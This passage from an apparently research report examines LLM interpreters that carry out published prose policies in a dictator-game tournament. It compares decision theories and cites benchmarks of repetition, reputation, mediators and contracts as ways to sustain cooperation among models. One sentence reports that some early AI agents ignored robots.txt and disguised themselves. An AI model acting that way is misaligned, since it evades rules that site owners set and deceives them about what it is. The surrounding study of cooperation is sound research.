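3. The interpreter follows the text.
4. The others can foresee how the interpreter will read it.

If all four premises hold, and the other players know they do, those players can rely on the policy. A fixed text and an obedient interpreter are enough to bind the author, but other players can't rely on the policy unless they can also read the text and foresee its effect. If a seller instructs its bargaining agent never to accept less than $60, a buyer who sees only the agent's messages can't tell this limit from a bluff, even if the agent always obeys. The agents in the MIT, Paradigm and Softmax contests were all in this position.

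Each premise can fail. Suppose Ben publishes "I share with anyone who would share with me" and privately tells the interpreter to take from Ann. If he can do this after publication, he hasn't fixed the instructions the interpreter follows. If he did it earlier, Ann has read only part of his policy. Glass's tournament prevents this because the prompt contains only the organiser's instructions and the two policies. A company that runs its own agent controls everything the agent reads, so outsiders would need an inspector, or a trustworthy record of every prompt, to rule out a private instruction.

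Ben could also publish one document and run another. The policies in Glass's paper are printed directly from the released files, so they match the text that the interpreter read. Publication gives much less assurance on the open web. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, report that online platforms often secretly block or degrade people's AI agents. They propose that platforms disclose how they treat agents, and that agents declare their purpose and whom they act for. Each side could then read what the other had disclosed, but someone would still have to check that the platform's software follows its disclosed policy.

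A published rule may also have nothing that reliably enforces it. For example, many websites have a robots.txt file that lists the pages automated visitors should leave alone, but compliance is voluntary. Pattison and colleagues note that most older programs that collect web pages respect the file, while some early AI agents ignored it and disguised themselves.

In the third case, Ben names Claude Opus 4.6 as his interpreter, but its provider replaces the model between publication and play. The new model may interpret Ben's unchanged text differently. Something similar happened in Glass's rerun, when Claude Opus 4.8 replaced Claude Fable 5 in eight rounds. Glass marks those decisions in his data. An organiser can name a model and save its answers, but usually only the company that runs the model can prevent changes to it. Parties who don't trust that company would need a copy of the model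 on a computer that none of them controls.

Finally, two models may interpret the same clause differently, as they did over whether Cooperation coalition should share with Anti-exploiter. The coalition's author is bound by the appointed interpreter's decision, but Anti-exploiter's author can't be sure in advance what it will be.

A tournament's rules can therefore guarantee that the text is fixed and that everyone's interpreter reads the same text, but not that the model will follow it, or will do so in the way others expect. Outside a tournament, all four premises must be enforced or tested.

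### No later moment at which to deviate

Glass argues that an author in his game cannot deviate unobserved after submitting a policy. The interpreter derives each decision from the text, so an author who wants to take where Mirror shares has to submit a different text, and the other policies will respond to that text.

Suppose Ann submits Mirror but has a button that lets her override it. In any single round against another player, taking earns her 0.677 more than sharing, and she can no longer affect how that player treats her. If she takes in all nine of her rounds as dictator and nobody expected it, her total rises from 59.06 to 61.04. The gain is small because one of those rounds is against her own copy, where she also loses the recipient's share. If the others know about the button, however, her text is no longer evidence of what she will do. Players with conditional policies then have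 reason to treat her like Selfish, and her total falls to 40.43, so she is better off without the button.

Glass adds that every conditional opponent would treat the altered text differently, but his results contradict this. As a dictator, Conditional cooperator differs from Mirror only because it takes from Generous, and Chivalry is the only conditional policy that punishes it for this. In a pool without Chivalry, taking from Generous would increase its payoff. Binding an author to a text makes sharing worthwhile only if enough of the other policies test for that sharing.

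### The causal and the functional account

Decision theorists disagree about how to describe this. According to causal decision theory, people should choose the option with the best effects and treat everything they can't influence as settled. According to functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed in 2017, people should choose as if they were setting the result of their decision procedure, including in any copy or prediction of it that someone else has made.

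Causal and functional decision theory recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor put $1 million in a closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. You may also take an open box containing $1,000. A causal theorist takes both, because the choice can't change what is already in the closed box. A functional theorist takes only the closed box, because the prediction depended on the same reasoning that now produces the choice.

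When Glass announced the game in 2025, he named functional decision theory as one of its themes. His paper concludes that open policies reward functional reasoning over causal reasoning. For a self-interested causal theorist who considers each round separately, taking is always better. A functional theorist also considers how a disposition to take affects others' responses, and therefore writes a policy of sharing.

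The causal theorist has a good reply to Glass's objection. Each author's only decision is which text to submit before play begins. The organiser puts that text in the prompt, so it causally affects the other players' moves. An author who foresees this will write a conditional policy without needing a new theory. The objection applies to a causal theorist who makes a new choice each round, which Glass's game doesn't allow.

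Work on Newcomb's problem connects the two accounts. Schwarz explains that one suggestion is for people to bind themselves in advance to taking only the closed box, in case they ever face the problem. A further argument is that they don't need to be bound, and should deliberately choose whatever act people who do well in that situation are disposed to choose. This thought leads to functional decision theory and its relatives. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* proposes the change of name in its title and treats the functional and causal theories as answers to different questions, so that comparing them as rivals is odd.

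If Ann kept her override button, whether she pressed it could depend on her decision theory. A causal theorist would press it, and anyone who knew this would ignore her written policy. A functional theorist might leave it alone, but the other players would benefit from her restraint only if they could tell how she reasoned. Removing the button lets them rely on her policy without knowing anything about her theory or her character.

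The theories can also differ over authors who reason alike but can't influence one another. A functional theorist treats their choices as a single decision. Glass calculates what altruistic authors should submit, both as individuals and as a coordinated group. Conditional policies do best in both calculations, so the dispute makes little practical difference in this case.

The interpreter may also favour one of the theories. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that repeated Glass's tournament, each preferred functional decision theory in all 100 answers. Such a preference shouldn't matter when a policy is clear, but it could make a model more likely to choose sharing when two Mirrors meet. Training can change these preferences. Kimi K2.6 became 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct after reinforcement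 learning (training through rewards) in prisoner's dilemmas against a copy of itself. It is unclear whether changing the theory a model states would also change how it carries out other people's policies.

### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

Published policies are only one way to make cooperation pay. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared four others:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again and remember the last three rounds. Each round has an 80% chance of leading to another.
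- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round and see their partners' recent record. In a fuller version, they also see the records of those partners' earlier partners.
- **Mediators.** A third party with a published plan moves for any player who delegates to it. The plan can depend on who else delegates.
- **Contracts.** Players agree on payments to one another that depend on their moves.

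For mediators and contracts, each model proposed a plan. The models voted on the proposals, then played under the winning one. Each model could still decline to delegate to the mediator or sign the contract.

The experiments used the prisoner's dilemma and three other games. In the public goods game, three players contribute to a pool that grows by half and is then divided equally, so contributors get back only half of each unit they put in. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers name prices from $2 to $5, and each gains by undercutting the other by a dollar until both reach $2. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

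The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, all instructed to maximise their own points. Neutral labels replaced the usual names of the moves. Each model made 8,586 decisions. The table rescales payoffs so that 0 is the result if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates.

| Device | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Average | Average after selection |
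|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediators | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

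The last column comes from a simulation in which models with higher payoffs became more common over 1,000 steps. The scores measure payoffs, so they only roughly indicate how often the models cooperated.

In theory, each of these devices can sustain full cooperation between rational players if future rounds are likely enough and, for reputation, if players see the fuller record. The large differences between the devices therefore reflect how well the models used them. The two that bind players, contracts and mediation, did best in the mixed population. Contracts had an advantage because they change the payoffs. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as keeping the money, whatever the others did. Under mediation, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even when it was in their interest.

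Binding commitments aren't always necessary, since repeated play did almost as well once selection had removed the weaker models. More surprisingly, reputation failed, as models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. A published policy makes a record unnecessary because an interpreter can read it before the players meet.

Tewolde and colleagues excluded some familiar devices because they can't solve these dilemmas. Non-binding talk leaves defection as the better move. An unconditional advance commitment by one player to cooperate also fails, because the other player then does best by defecting. The result changes if the commitment is conditional. Suppose Ann commits to cooperate only if Ben does, and Ben reads this before choosing. In the prisoner's dilemma from this report's earlier examples, Ben would then earn 3 by cooperating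 and 1 by defecting.

*Solving dilemma games with evolving conditional commitments* (Oechssler, 2026) studies one-sided commitments of this kind in a broad class of dilemmas. Each player commits to a contribution that depends on what the others contribute. As the game recurs and players adjust their commitments, contributions converge to a point where nobody could gain without someone else losing. No central authority has to enforce a joint agreement, but each player's own commitment must still be binding.

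### Could publication do part of a mediator's work?

Glass describes his interpreter as a mediator without a strategy of its own. A mediator commits to a plan that players can choose to join, whereas his interpreter only carries out conditions that the players wrote. He suggests that without the mediator's plan, the only remaining benefit is that players can understand one another. If so, adding published policies to the comparison by Tewolde and colleagues would show how much of a mediator's success comes from its commitment and how much from helping players understand one another.

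That comparison wouldn't separate the two, because a policy in his game is binding as well as readable. A better test would vary the two properties independently, with the same games, models and instruction to maximise points. Each model would write a policy before play, under one of four conditions:

| | The model chooses its own move later | An interpreter makes the move from the text |
|---|---|---|
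| **Other side cannot read the policy** | Ordinary one-shot play | Binding without publication |
| **Other side can read the policy** | Publication without binding | Both, as in the dictator game |

If publishing policies without binding players to them raised scores well above the 0.07 of ordinary play, then being able to read each other's policies would help by itself. In theory it won't, because players can ignore their own published policies. Binding players to unpublished policies should also fail, since no policy could respond to another. If only the combination succeeded, comparing its score with the mediators' 0.70 would show whether the mediator's own plan adds anything. One strong model should interpret all the policies, so that a weak player's policy doesn't fail merely because the weak player carries it out.

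Glass also suggests that the same reasoning leads models to defect against an opponent whose policy they can't read and to cooperate conditionally when they can read it. His tournament doesn't show this. The interpreter shared in 55 of 81 decisions (68%), but it was following instructions written by others and had no payoff of its own. Tewolde and colleagues found that their models almost never mentioned being easy to understand as a reason for a move. This reason might come up more often if opponents could read the models' policies, and the proposed experiment would show whether it does.

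### Contracts that refer to each other's text

*Definable and Contractible Contracts* (Peters and Szentes, 2012) develops a formal counterpart to open policies, in which each player's contract makes their action depend on the other players' contracts. An earlier version (Peters and Szentes, 2009) gives the example of a Pennsylvania tax law that exempts workers who live in another state if that state has a "reciprocal" agreement. The other state needs a law like Pennsylvania's, because if it exempted Pennsylvanians unconditionally, Pennsylvania would have no reason to exempt anyone in return. The definition of a reciprocal law therefore refers to itself.

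Some related work avoids an endless regress by restricting which contracts players can write, as Celik and Peters, in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, note. Peters and Szentes instead show that an ordinary formal language can already express the self-reference. In the two-player case, the construction works like this:

1. Give every possible text its own number.
2. Write a template: "Cooperate if the other contract's number is the number of the text produced by taking text number __ and filling its blank with its own number. Otherwise defect."
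3. Suppose the template is text number 500. Write 500 in its blank.
4. The completed contract now requires the other contract's number to match that of template 500 with 500 in its blank. **That text is the completed contract itself.**

If both players sign this contract, the numbers match and they cooperate. Any other contract has a different number, so a player who signed this one defects against it. The contract works like CliqueBot. For games in which everyone knows all the payoffs, Peters and Szentes prove a folk theorem much like Tennenholtz's for programs. But their language can also express a contract that accepts every text with the same meaning. No computer program can always check that condition. A language model can try to check it for prose, though it may make mistakes.

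The theory relies on courts to provide redress when someone breaks a contract, which helps ensure that players follow the text. It also relies on a formal language to make the contract's meaning certain, so that everyone can foresee its result. When a policy is written in prose, the interpreter replaces both the courts and the formal language.

Peters and Szentes regard it as a failure if someone outside has to choose the outcome, because the contracts are meant to settle it. This can happen when contracts allow more than one outcome. If two firms each promise a high price provided that the other charges one, both high and low prices are consistent with the contracts. It can also happen when contracts contradict each other, such as when two economists are each guaranteed the highest salary in the department. The interpreter in the dictator game made such a choice when Mirror met itself, and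 to that extent it was more of a mediator than Glass's description allows.

Private information imposes another limit, because a contract can reveal what its author knows and other players may exploit this. Peters and Szentes show that when players have private information, contracts that depend on other players' contracts generally support fewer outcomes than a central designer could. Publishing policies may therefore be a poorer substitute for a mediator in bargaining, where players have private values to protect, than in the dictator game, where they have none.

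### Reliable policies that punish each other

Even if all four premises hold, the players may not cooperate. Cooperation coalition and Chivalry both reward cooperation and punish selfishness, and both state their rules openly. But they take from each other because their rules differ on how to treat unconditional givers. This happened under all three main interpreters, so the conflict doesn't come from a misreading. Glass compares it to a failed first contact between two civilisations with nearly identical morals, each of which correctly sees that the other violates its code.

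The pair earn 40% less by fighting than they would have by sharing, although the two norms produce stable populations that are almost equally well off. The pair fight even when no unconditional giver is present, because each policy punishes the other for how it would treat one.

Both authors would gain by agreeing to exempt each other's policies from punishment, but the exemption would weaken Chivalry's protection of givers. That protection depends on reliably punishing those who exploit givers, and other exploiters could try to write policies that qualify for the same exemption. The authors would also have to agree before submitting their policies. Once play begins, neither can call off the punishment because their submitted policies bind them, just as neither can take when their policy requires sharing.
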